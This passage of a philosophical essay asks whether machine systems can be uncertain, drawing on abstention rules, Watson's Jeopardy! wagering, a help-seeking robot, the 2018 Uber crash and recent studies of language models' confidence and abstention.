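Some of this information reaches the whole person. According to *Perception is rich and probabilistic*, what researchers decode from the visual and prefrontal cortex correlates with the confidence that people report. But some of it is lost. In an experiment that Block describes, epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains judged whether noisy pictures showed faces or houses. Their choices depended on the strength of the evidence for both, but their confidence did not depend on the evidence for the option they had rejected. Someone who narrowly preferred "face" could therefore be as confident as someone with the same evidence for a face and almost none for a house. A level split in a person can evidently be partial, since doubt can affect the choice without affecting the confidence.

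### Does the person who reads the number count?

Many networks have no alarm attached and show their output to a person. When a doctor reads "0.85" next to a scan and orders another test, the number has led to hesitation and a search for information. This meets Rosa's condition if the doctor and the program together form the larger system. But then a barometer reading that makes a walker hesitate at the door would also count as uncertainty, and it would no longer make sense to ask whether a doubt belongs to the instrument or to its reader. Whether the program's 0.85 counted as uncertainty would also depend on how careful the doctor reading it was.

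It is simpler to say that the doctor is uncertain. She reads the figure, forms her own credence and acts on it, just as she would if she had found the figure in a printed table. Her credence explains the second test, so we don't need to attribute doubt to the program.

Other arrangements of people and machines are harder to divide up in this way. Philosophers often treat companies and states as agents, and some now ask whether groups that include AI systems are agents too. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, includes a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy. In its description of the workshop, the university calls it plausible that corporations have agency beyond that of their members. If so, a corporation might also have doubts that none of its members has.

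Suppose a hospital's software sends every scan with a score between 0.2 and 0.9 to a second radiologist. When a scan scores 0.85, a clerk books the appointment and a nurse postpones the operation. Neither of them sees the score or has an opinion about the diagnosis, and the radiologist has not yet looked at the scan. The hospital is still delaying an irreversible step and gathering evidence because of the score. Since no individual's doubt explains the delay, the case for calling the hospital itself uncertain is much stronger than in the example of the single doctor. The clerk and the nurse are part of the larger system because they carry out what the score triggers, whether or not they understand it. If the manager then clears the backlog by telling them to go ahead with every operation where the scan scored above 0.8, the hospital will treat this patient's diagnosis as settled, although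 the software still gives it 0.85.

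## Does it matter how the option to abstain is built in?

The hospital's rule for unclear scans is separate from the software that scores them. Engineers could instead have trained the software to output "unclear" itself. Either way, the system can abstain, which means responding without choosing any of its defined answers. Schuster (2024) argues in *Abstaining Machine Learning* that the difference matters, because only a system that has learned to abstain does something comparable to suspending judgement.

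### An added rule or a learned response

The two main reasons for a classifier to abstain are that the input is ambiguous or that it is an outlier. Suppose a network sorts photographs of dogs into huskies, Labradors, dachshunds and retrievers. A dog with the build of a retriever and the coat of a Labrador is ambiguous, because more than one answer is likely. A cat is an outlier, because it looks unlike anything in the training data. A husky in the snow might also be an outlier if all the training photographs showed dogs in summer, even though husky is one of the categories.

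Schuster calls abstention "attached" when a separate step handles it. This step can run before the classifier and compare a photograph with the training photographs to catch outliers. To catch ambiguous cases, it has to run after the classifier has picked its most likely answer, and it withholds that answer if the confidence is below a cut-off. The cut-off alone may not catch the cat, since a network that has to divide a total confidence of 1 among four dog breeds could give "husky" 0.95.

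In a merged system, "abstain" is one of the network's own outputs. Engineers can train it with labels, by marking blurred photographs and cats as cases for abstention. This takes a lot of work, and the pictures that people find difficult are often not the ones that the network gets wrong. The alternative is to leave the labels alone and change the loss function, which scores each response during training:

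| Response | Loss |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 1 |
| Abstention | α |

If the most likely answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining always costs α. The network should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than α, or

p < 1 − α

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. If the penalty for abstaining, α, is 0.2, the network should abstain whenever its top probability is below 0.8. α should be no higher than (m − 1)/m, the error rate of a random guess among m answers, which is 0.5 for two answers and 0.75 for four. With a higher penalty the network would never abstain, because the most likely of m answers always has a probability of at least 1/m.

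### Which question does "I don't know" answer?

A doctor who suspends judgement about whether a tumour is malignant takes a neutral position on that question. Schuster argues that an attached rule can't do this, because the classifier has already output "malignant" and the rule only checks whether that output is certain enough, which is a different question. In a merged system, abstention is a third possible response to the original question, alongside "malignant" and "benign".

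Schuster sees another difference between the two kinds of training. When some training pictures are labelled "abstain", that becomes one more right answer, and the network learns it exactly as it learns "husky". This resembles judging that a question has no definite answer, which arguably isn't suspending judgement at all. Without such labels, every picture has an ordinary right answer, and the network learns to abstain only when trying to give it is too risky. Schuster compares this with the more familiar state of not knowing an answer that better evidence might reveal.

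But an attached rule can produce the same behaviour. If a plain classifier's probabilities are accurate, a cut-off of 0.8 makes it abstain on exactly the pictures where an ideal merged network with an α of 0.2 would abstain. A functionalist can still care about differences inside the two systems, but these may be small. Moving the cut-off into the network as an extra unit, as with the bear alarm's 0.8 rule, would hardly change which question the system answers.

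An attached rule is easier to adjust when the stakes change. If mistakes become more serious, a program can raise the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.95 before the next picture arrives. Engineers would have to retrain a merged network of the kind Schuster describes, because training fixes its α.

Learning to abstain can also be mere pattern recognition. Schuster describes two experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues with a merged network, in which no training picture was labelled "abstain". In the first, the researchers gave random labels to 10 per cent of the training pictures and added a smudge to each of these. In the second, they randomly labelled all the pictures of monkeys. The network learned to associate abstention with smudges in the first experiment and with monkeys in the second. Heat maps showed that the parts of a picture that most influenced the output were the smudge or the typical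 features of a monkey.

Schuster considers this a strength of merged systems, because they can explain an abstention by pointing to something in the picture, while an attached system can report only that its confidence was too low. But a smudge is a better reason to doubt what label a picture had than to doubt what animal it shows. The network may have learned to avoid smudges much as sceptics think the dolphin learned to avoid tones that had brought it timeouts. The attached system's report of low confidence sounds more like the explanation someone in doubt would give.

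### Does abstaining require an opinion about one's evidence?

Some philosophers think suspending judgement takes more than neutrality. Schuster quotes Raleigh, who holds that it requires "a belief or opinion that one cannot yet tell" what the answer is. *Managing Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* defends a similar view and proposes applying it to machines. This view seems to favour attached systems, since they at least check how well supported an answer is.

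Schuster replies that someone must be undecided before they can assess their indecision, whereas an attached system has already chosen an answer. Schuster adds that the classifier and the rule may be two systems, in which case the rule isn't assessing its own evidence.

The reply about indecision is weak. If a classifier gives "malignant" 0.51 and "benign" 0.49, picking the larger number doesn't amount to deciding between them. The program could check the numbers against the cut-off before picking one, with the same result. Schuster also acknowledges in a footnote that, for Raleigh, a person's opinion about their evidence is part of what makes them undecided, so the opinion doesn't have to come after the indecision.

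The other reply depends on where the system's boundary lies. If the classifier and the rule together form the larger system, that system is checking its own output. Even so, comparing a number with 0.8 barely counts as having an opinion about evidence. Merged networks come no closer to having one. The loss function weighs the penalty for abstaining against the penalty for a mistake during training, but the trained network need not represent either penalty or the quality of its evidence. If Raleigh is right, neither simple design suspends judgement. Friedman holds that suspension needs no belief about oneself, but even if she is right, the way the option was built in doesn't settle whether the system suspends judgement, because neither design guarantees the sensitivity to new information that she expects.

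Uncertainty is broader than suspended judgement, so a system that never suspends judgement may still be unsure. How the system uses its confidence helps show whether it is.

### Watson's bets

IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Contestants press a buzzer to answer a clue. A right answer adds the clue's value to their score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Watson’s Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain that Watson tried to buzz when its confidence in its best answer exceeded a threshold, normally about 50 per cent. At that level the expected change in score is zero. This is Chow's rule with an α of 0.5, since the score for staying silent is halfway between the scores for a right and a wrong answer.

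Near the end of a game, Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing depended on the score. The researchers calculated it for a final clue worth $2,000, with the opponents on $13,000 and $6,600. With slightly less than $13,000, Watson should buzz at a confidence of 0.12 or higher, but with slightly more, it should buzz only at 0.65 or higher, because it had a lead to protect. In one practice game the threshold fell to zero, because a wrong answer would have left Watson no worse off than not buzzing.

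Some clues, called Daily Doubles, require a contestant to place a bet before seeing the clue. Tesauro (2011), in *Watson’s wagering strategies*, divides the decision into two questions: how likely the player is to be right, and how much a given bet would change the player's chances of winning. Watson combined them in a formula, where p is its confidence and V is its estimated chance of winning the game from a given score:

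value of a bet = p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet)

In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and each of its opponents had $4,200. The best bet by this formula depended heavily on p:

| Confidence | Best bet |
|---|---|
| 45% | $5, the minimum |
| 75% | About $9,300 |
| 85% | $11,000, everything it had |

Watson's confidence was 75 per cent because it had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly. It bet $6,700, since the engineers had added a penalty for risk. In simulations, Watson won 61 per cent of games with an older set of betting rules that ignored confidence. With the new betting method, it won 64 per cent when its confidence was fixed and 67 per cent when its confidence changed during the game.

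Watson therefore revised its confidence on new evidence, took account of the stakes and did not buzz when an answer was too risky. Before a Daily Double, its confidence was also an estimate of its own reliability. It was weaker at seeking information. Once all the Daily Doubles had gone, it chose low-value clues to learn what kind of answers a category required, but it picked the category by the number and value of the clues left, not by how unsure it was. Whether it buzzed always depended on an attached threshold, so by Schuster's test Watson never suspended judgement about a clue. Even so, its use of confidence was much closer to an uncertain agent's than that of a network that has only learned to abstain on smudges.

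### A robot that asks which bowl

If someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, the robot should ask which they mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this. A language model writes four possible plans, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The robot discards every option below a cut-off, acts if exactly one is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

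Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both are above the cut-off and the robot asks, but if the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl. The researchers chose the cut-off by a method called conformal prediction. They collected 400 example situations, recorded the probability the model gave to the right plan in each, and set the cut-off low enough that the right plan would be above it in a chosen share of new situations, such as 85 per cent.

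In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the system arrived at a correct plan 87 per cent of the time and asked for help in 67 per cent of trials. When the robot always followed the model's top-ranked plan, that plan was correct only 62 per cent of the time.

The cut-off is added to an unchanged language model, so it is attached in Schuster's sense. But the claim that an attached system has already made its choice doesn't fit this robot. When two plans survive the cut-off, the robot has not settled on either. It asks the person for information that bears directly on which plan to follow, and the answer determines what it does next.

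But a high success rate doesn't show that the model's probabilities reflect real doubt. The statistical guarantee holds even if they are inaccurate, because the cut-off is then set lower, which leaves more plans for the person to choose from. When Ren and colleagues replaced the model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent but requests for help rose to 86 per cent. The original model could reach the same success rate with fewer questions, which is better evidence that its probabilities reflect doubt.

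The cut-off does not account for how serious a mistake would be, so it stays the same whether the robot might put a drink in the wrong place or start a fire. The system also assumes that the description of the scene is correct. If the camera software reports a metal bowl as plastic, nothing prompts the robot to ask.

### The labels that kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

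| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

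A driver who couldn't tell what was ahead would probably slow down and keep watching it. The software didn't respond this way, although its changing labels look like wavering from the outside. The car slowed slightly before the emergency only because it was approaching a planned turn. Each new label also made the software disregard the object's earlier movements when predicting its path. The less stable the classification was, the less evidence the software used, which is almost the opposite of seeking information.

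The software could abstain by labeling an object "other", which meant unknown. Regardless of how the engineers had built that label in, it made the car less cautious, because the software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. Although the delay resembles hesitation, it lasted one second however strong the evidence was, and it postponed braking, which was the cautious action.

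The NTSB says the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it lists Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's label changes. The software can then use a person's movement across the road to predict their path, even if it can't tell whether to label them a pedestrian, a bicycle or something else.

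## Do language models act on their own uncertainty?

Uber's software kept changing its label for the woman, but the changes didn't make the car more careful. Language models raise the opposite problem, because their caution may not come from uncertainty. A chatbot may reply "I don't know" only because it has learned to decline questions about obscure people, or to decline whenever a prompt recommends caution. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence causes it to decline. In four phases, they measured the model's confidence, gave it the option to decline, changed its activations, and finally told it how confident it had to be before answering.

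### Confidence first, the way out later

The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, one of them correct. In the first phase the model had to choose one of the four, and it was right 63.7 per cent of the time. They took its confidence to be the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling with T = 4.1. This is a large correction, which would turn a raw probability of 0.99 into about 0.75 in a choice between two options.

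In the second phase, GPT-4o received the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. It abstained 56.6 per cent of the time and answered 69.1 per cent of the remaining questions correctly. If it had abstained at random, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed near 63.7 per cent, so its abstentions were only mildly selective.

Kumaran and colleagues then compared four ways of predicting which questions GPT-4o would skip. Pseudo-R² is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one.

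| Predictor | How the researchers measured it | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability of the chosen option in the first phase | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | How often GPT-4o was right in 20 runs with the options shuffled | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording | A numerical summary of the question's meaning | 0.017 |
| Available knowledge | How closely the question matched Wikipedia articles | 0.005 |

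Confidence was by far the best predictor of whether GPT-4o abstained, and difficulty added little once the researchers controlled for confidence. This counts against the idea that GPT-4o just skips questions that are hard in general or that concern certain topics. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o abstains on about 73 per cent of questions at a confidence of 0.57, half at about 0.77, and still about 27 per cent at 0.97.

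Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left out a Llama model that abstained on only 4 per cent of questions, so their results describe models that readily abstain when given the option.

### Changing the activations

A prediction doesn't establish a cause, so in the third phase the researchers used activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. They could do this only with Gemma, because they didn't have access to GPT-4o's activations. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, including 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They subtracted the average activations on the second set from those on the first to get a "high confidence" vector, and reversed it to get a "low confidence" vector. The largest vector they added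 was only about 6 per cent of the usual size of the activations.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest push towards high confidence cut it to 7.0 per cent. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2 per cent under the strongest low-confidence push and 53.7 per cent under the strongest high-confidence push, so pushing towards high confidence made Gemma answer more often but not more accurately.

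Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1 per cent of the effect to confidence shifting from the option of abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. A small direct effect remained.

The way they built the vectors weakens this interpretation. They ranked the questions by a margin, the probability of the best real answer minus the probability of abstaining:

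- high-confidence questions: 0.64 − 0.12 = 0.52
- low-confidence questions: 0.29 − 0.27 = 0.02

Confidence in the answer accounts for 0.35 of the 0.50 difference between these margins, and the abstain option itself accounts for the other 0.15. The vector may therefore partly encode a tendency to pick option 5. Adding the vector would then change how often Gemma picks option 5, whether or not that tendency is related to doubt.

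The figure of 67.1 per cent is even harder to interpret. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when "5" was more probable than each of the four answers. A shift of probability from "5" to the answers is therefore almost the same thing as abstaining less, and does little to explain it.

A follow-up experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) avoids the problem with the margins. Kumaran recorded the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for 100 answers that the model rated as very likely to be right and those for 100 that it rated as unlikely to be. Kumaran then removed whatever this vector shared with a similar one based on token probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence with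 the remaining vector still made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already rarely abstained. This is better evidence that something connected with confidence causes abstention, since the vector was built without using any preference for an abstain option.

### How much does confidence explain?

A pseudo-R² of 0.106 is much better than the alternatives but still low. Suppose someone forecasts the probability that GPT-4o will skip each question, and we score the forecasts by cross-entropy. Always saying 50 per cent would give an average loss of 0.693. Using the overall skip rate of 56.6 per cent lowers the loss to 0.684, and also using the model's confidence on each question lowers it to about 0.612.

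Measurement error probably explains some of the shortfall. The researchers measured confidence under one prompt and abstention under another, and with the fifth option present, GPT-4o's top choice among the four answers changed on 18 per cent of the questions. A noisy measure of confidence will predict behaviour less well than the confidence itself would. But the low figure rules out the possibility that GPT-4o simply compares this particular number with a fixed cut-off.

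The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. In the second phase, the researchers told the models that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one. A model could have chosen option 5 because it judged that all four answers were wrong. Someone sure that none of the options is right isn't in doubt, but would also have little confidence in any of the four when forced to choose. The prompt also recommended caution, so the even split at 77 per cent can't be a fixed trait of GPT-4o.

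Kumaran's follow-up addresses most of this worry. The models saw their earlier answers and chose whether to show them to a user or replace them with "I don't know", which is much harder to mistake for "none of the above". Stated confidence was still related to abstention when Kumaran removed the advice to be cautious, although the models abstained less.

### Telling a model how sure to be

The fourth phase of the original experiment also gave option 5 a clear meaning. The researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a cut-off, and otherwise to choose "5" to ask another model for advice. They varied the cut-off from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the cut-off rose, and its confidence from the first phase mattered about as much as the cut-off did. Together the two predicted abstention with a pseudo-R² of 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the cut-off alone.

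The researchers' fitted rule gives the cut-off at which GPT-4o is as likely to abstain as to answer:

even split = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

| Confidence | Even split if GPT-4o followed the instruction | Even split according to the fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

GPT-4o was far too cautious at every level. With a confidence of 80 per cent and a cut-off of 60 per cent, it should have answered but usually abstained. Still, its choice on the same question, with the same initial confidence, changed with the instructions, which would be hard to explain if it had merely learned to avoid certain questions.

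With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 abstained on less than 5 per cent of questions until the cut-off reached 80 per cent, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a cut-off of 100 per cent. Because they chose the prompt for its effect on abstention, the results show that Gemma can follow a cut-off under favourable wording, but they don't establish that it generally does.

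In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) to abstain if their probability of being right was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold and the wording of the instruction separately. With the threshold at 75 per cent, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, raising the threshold lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

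On 40 per cent of the questions, the least consistent version declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one, which can't happen if a model compares a fixed confidence with the threshold. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly.

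A line about the format of the reply produced most of the abstentions, so an observer who saw only the 91 per cent figure might wrongly conclude that these models were very uncertain. Larger models do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent they would all have scored higher by never answering.

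### Names that a model doesn't recognise

Moon's models were poor at applying a threshold, but a model might respond to its own ignorance in a less deliberate way. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation vector into a few components, called features, chosen from a very long list. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

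For all four types, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan". When the researchers boosted it in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions. Removing the corresponding direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Boosting the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

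The "unknown" feature also affected recall. Boosting it made later parts of the model attend less to a person's name, even a famous one, and the model normally retrieves facts about a person through this attention. Because the feature affects both refusal and recall, it plays part of the role of doubt. But the boost was about twice the normal size of the activations, some thirty times stronger in relative terms than the largest push Kumaran and colleagues used. Boosting random features by the same amount didn't produce the same results, so the effect is specific to this feature, but such a strong boost may exaggerate how much the feature matters in ordinary use.

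Recognising a name is also different from knowing the answer to a question. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This works well when the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays. But when someone asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. It had apparently treated knowing who Karpathy is as a reason to answer a question about his papers. A person can make this mistake too, but then they aren't in doubt about the question.

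Ferrando and colleagues also searched for a feature that would predict wrong answers. The best one, in an earlier Gemma model, was more active before a wrong answer than before a right one about 73 per cent of the time. It was also active on news reports in which the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" or a patient's condition was undisclosed. This raises Chalmers's problem of concepts and attitudes again, because the feature might represent the idea that something is unknown, regardless of who doesn't know it. A journalist can write that the cause of a fire is unknown while being sure that the report is accurate.

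Some neurons regulate a model's confidence more directly. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), researchers gave GPT-2 Small a sequence of 200 tokens followed by an exact copy. When they held one neuron near its average activation, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron normally keeps the predictions more spread out, which protects the model from high loss when it is wrong. The network does use something like caution here, but it concerns the next token, so it may reflect only uncertainty about wording.

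### When mistakes cost more

Besides opting out, uncertain agents take more care when mistakes have worse consequences. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer that they varied from 0.1 to 100. By the same arithmetic as for the forager's mushroom, answering is worthwhile at a confidence of at least 0.5 when the penalty is 1, about 0.91 when it is 10, and about 0.99 when it is 100. The models' stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, which is correct because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But their abstention rates barely changed either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67 per cent. With penalties of 10 or more, it made the best choice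 given its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding hardly helped.

Wang and colleagues then overruled the models' choices by applying these cut-offs to the models' stated confidence. With the higher penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.537 to −0.087. They take this as a sign that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it. The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because just making the models answer less often would also have raised their scores. Never answering would have scored 0, which is better than any of the ten models achieved on this test even with the right cut-offs.

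GPT-4o's choices followed a stated cut-off, though imperfectly, while the models in this experiment ignored penalties. One possible reason is that a model can compare its confidence with a cut-off directly, but must first convert a penalty into a cut-off. People who have doubts may also bet badly if they have never worked out the odds.

### Paying to ask an expert

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation along with the models' willingness to seek information. Seven open models could either answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert with a stated accuracy. A right answer from either source earned 1 point, but points were deducted for consulting the expert. If the expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the deduction is 0.1 points, consulting earns 0.7 points on average,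 so a model should consult the expert when its confidence in its own answer is below 0.7.

All seven models asked the expert more often when their confidence was lower. When waiting for the expert carried no penalty, they asked on between 38.3 and 97.9 per cent of the tenth of questions where they were least confident, depending on the model, and on between 0.0 and 52.0 per cent of the tenth where they were most confident. Taken alone, this pattern suggests that the models act on their own uncertainty.

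But whether asking was worthwhile had little effect on how often the models asked. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. In four models, a penalty of 0.1 points for waiting increased requests by 12 to 14 percentage points.

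The clearest failure came when the penalty for waiting was 1.5 points. Asking the expert then left a model with −0.5 points at best, while a wrong answer of its own scored 0. Asking was therefore a mistake however unsure a model was, yet the seven models asked between 20.8 and 94.1 per cent of the time. In a wider test of 46 models with the same penalty, 28 clearly asked on more than 5 per cent of the questions, and 16 clearly asked on more than half.

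Something other than doubt must explain many of these requests, and wording is one candidate. When no points were at stake, adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised the request rate in five of the seven models, by as much as 23 percentage points. The researchers also kept the question the same and copied activations between runs that differed in wording or in the penalty for asking. In half of their 36 comparisons, this reliably moved the model's preference in the expected direction, so the activations carry the influence of wording and penalty as well as that of any doubt.

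Poor arithmetic explains some of the rest. In a separate task with stated numbers, every model nearly always picked the larger of two numbers. Given the accuracies and costs, the models chose the better action only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of the time, but this rose to 83.4 to 99.7 per cent when the researchers supplied both expected scores. Supplying the scores alongside real questions was much less successful. In the original version of this test, three models' own answers became 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points less accurate, and no model had a significantly better total score.

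Training the models on the task cut their losses from bad choices by 59 to 87 per cent. It also made them less consistent between situations where asking had the same expected value, so they seem to have learned mainly which prices go with asking, rather than a general way of weighing confidence against price. In another task, a separate program that did this weighing, using each model's confidence in each answer, beat the models' own decisions by 0.180 to 0.273 points per question. But a program that used only the model's average accuracy, treating every question alike, did just as well, so most of the gain came from handling the prices correctly.

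Commercial products can be more selective about web searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 400 questions, some about well-known facts and some about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90 per cent of the news questions and only 1 per cent of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20 per cent of the news questions and often declined to answer instead of searching. The first two did worse on news questions that made no explicit reference to time, with scores falling from about 0.72 to below 0.6, so they evidently respond partly to dates and similar cues. A recent date is a good reason to expect one's information to be out of date, but a fixed rule to search whenever a question mentions the current year would produce the same behaviour.

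### When the activations, the words and the choices disagree

Confidence can show up in a model's activations, in what it writes and in what it does, and the three often differ. In the original experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the models' stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with the confidence calculated from token probabilities. Stated confidence was worse than calculated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but adding it to the token probabilities improved predictions of abstention in all four models.

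Both measures may reflect a richer state inside the model. A linear probe on Gemma 3's activations just before the model answered explained 39 per cent of the variation in stated confidence and 58 per cent in the other measure. With activations from after the question but before the answer options, it explained almost none of the variation in either. Only the steering experiments show whether the model uses this information.

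In Kumaran's follow-up, the stated confidence of eight models was generally better at predicting whether a model would later stand behind its answer than whether the answer was right. That alone proves little, because the same can be true of perfectly calibrated confidence. If a perfectly calibrated student skips every question on which she is less than 70 per cent sure, her confidence predicts her skipping perfectly, but it can't predict her mistakes perfectly, because she would be right on many of the questions she skips.

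To get around this, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. In the four models without a reasoning stage, the remainder still distinguished answers the model would keep from those it would withdraw, typically 64 per cent of the time. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, separately from any estimate of whether the answer is right.

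However, a mistaken estimate would produce the same pattern. If a model doubts a correct answer, the doubt will lower its stated confidence and make it withdraw the answer, but won't predict an error. A state that makes a model both report low confidence and withhold answers plays much of the role of doubt, even if it is often misplaced.

The activations of Gemma 4 give Kumaran's interpretation more support. Just after the model had answered, a probe could tell answers the model would later keep from those it would withdraw 94 per cent of the time, but could tell right answers from wrong ones only 66 per cent of the time. The directions in the activations that marked these two distinctions were almost unrelated. Along the direction for keeping or withdrawing, the 2,000 answers formed two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7 per cent of them, almost exactly the share that the model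 later withdrew. This looks more like a decision already made than a degree of confidence, although nobody had yet asked the model to decide.

The tone of a model's writing can also fail to match its other states. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in the activations controls how uncertain a model sounds. This direction was only moderately correlated with semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. A mismatch between the two predicted false answers better than semantic uncertainty alone. Adjusting the tone to match semantic uncertainty reduced confident false answers by about 30 per cent on short-answer questions. This helps the reader, but it does not necessarily make the model more likely to check a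 source.

When a model's words and choices conflict, the choices often deserve more weight. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew various people, films and songs. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and boosting the "unknown" feature only slightly changed its replies about known ones. Yet the same feature strongly affected whether it refused to answer questions about them. It is more sensible to conclude that Gemma's reports are poor than that nothing in it works like doubt.

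Choices can also mislead, as the requests for help at a guaranteed loss show. A choice is good evidence of doubt only if it changes with the evidence or the stakes, but not with the wording alone. By that standard, GPT-4o's response to different cut-offs is good evidence of what it was unsure of, but the 91 per cent abstention rate in Moon's experiment is almost no evidence of what the models there were unsure of.

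The most difficult conflict to interpret is when a model expresses doubt but makes a reckless choice. Suppose that a model gives a confidence of 60 per cent that two medicines are safe together, but recommends taking both however harmful it is told a mistake would be. A researcher could replace the description of the harm with an instruction to answer only when confidence is above 90 per cent. If the model now holds back on the questions where its stated confidence is low, it can use its uncertainty but can't work out how the harm of a mistake should affect its choice. If it still recommends both medicines, the researcher could push its activations towards low confidence. If the stated figure then falls to 30 per cent but the recommendation stays the same, the figure reflects something inside the model, but the model isn't treating the safety of the medicines as an open question in this decision.
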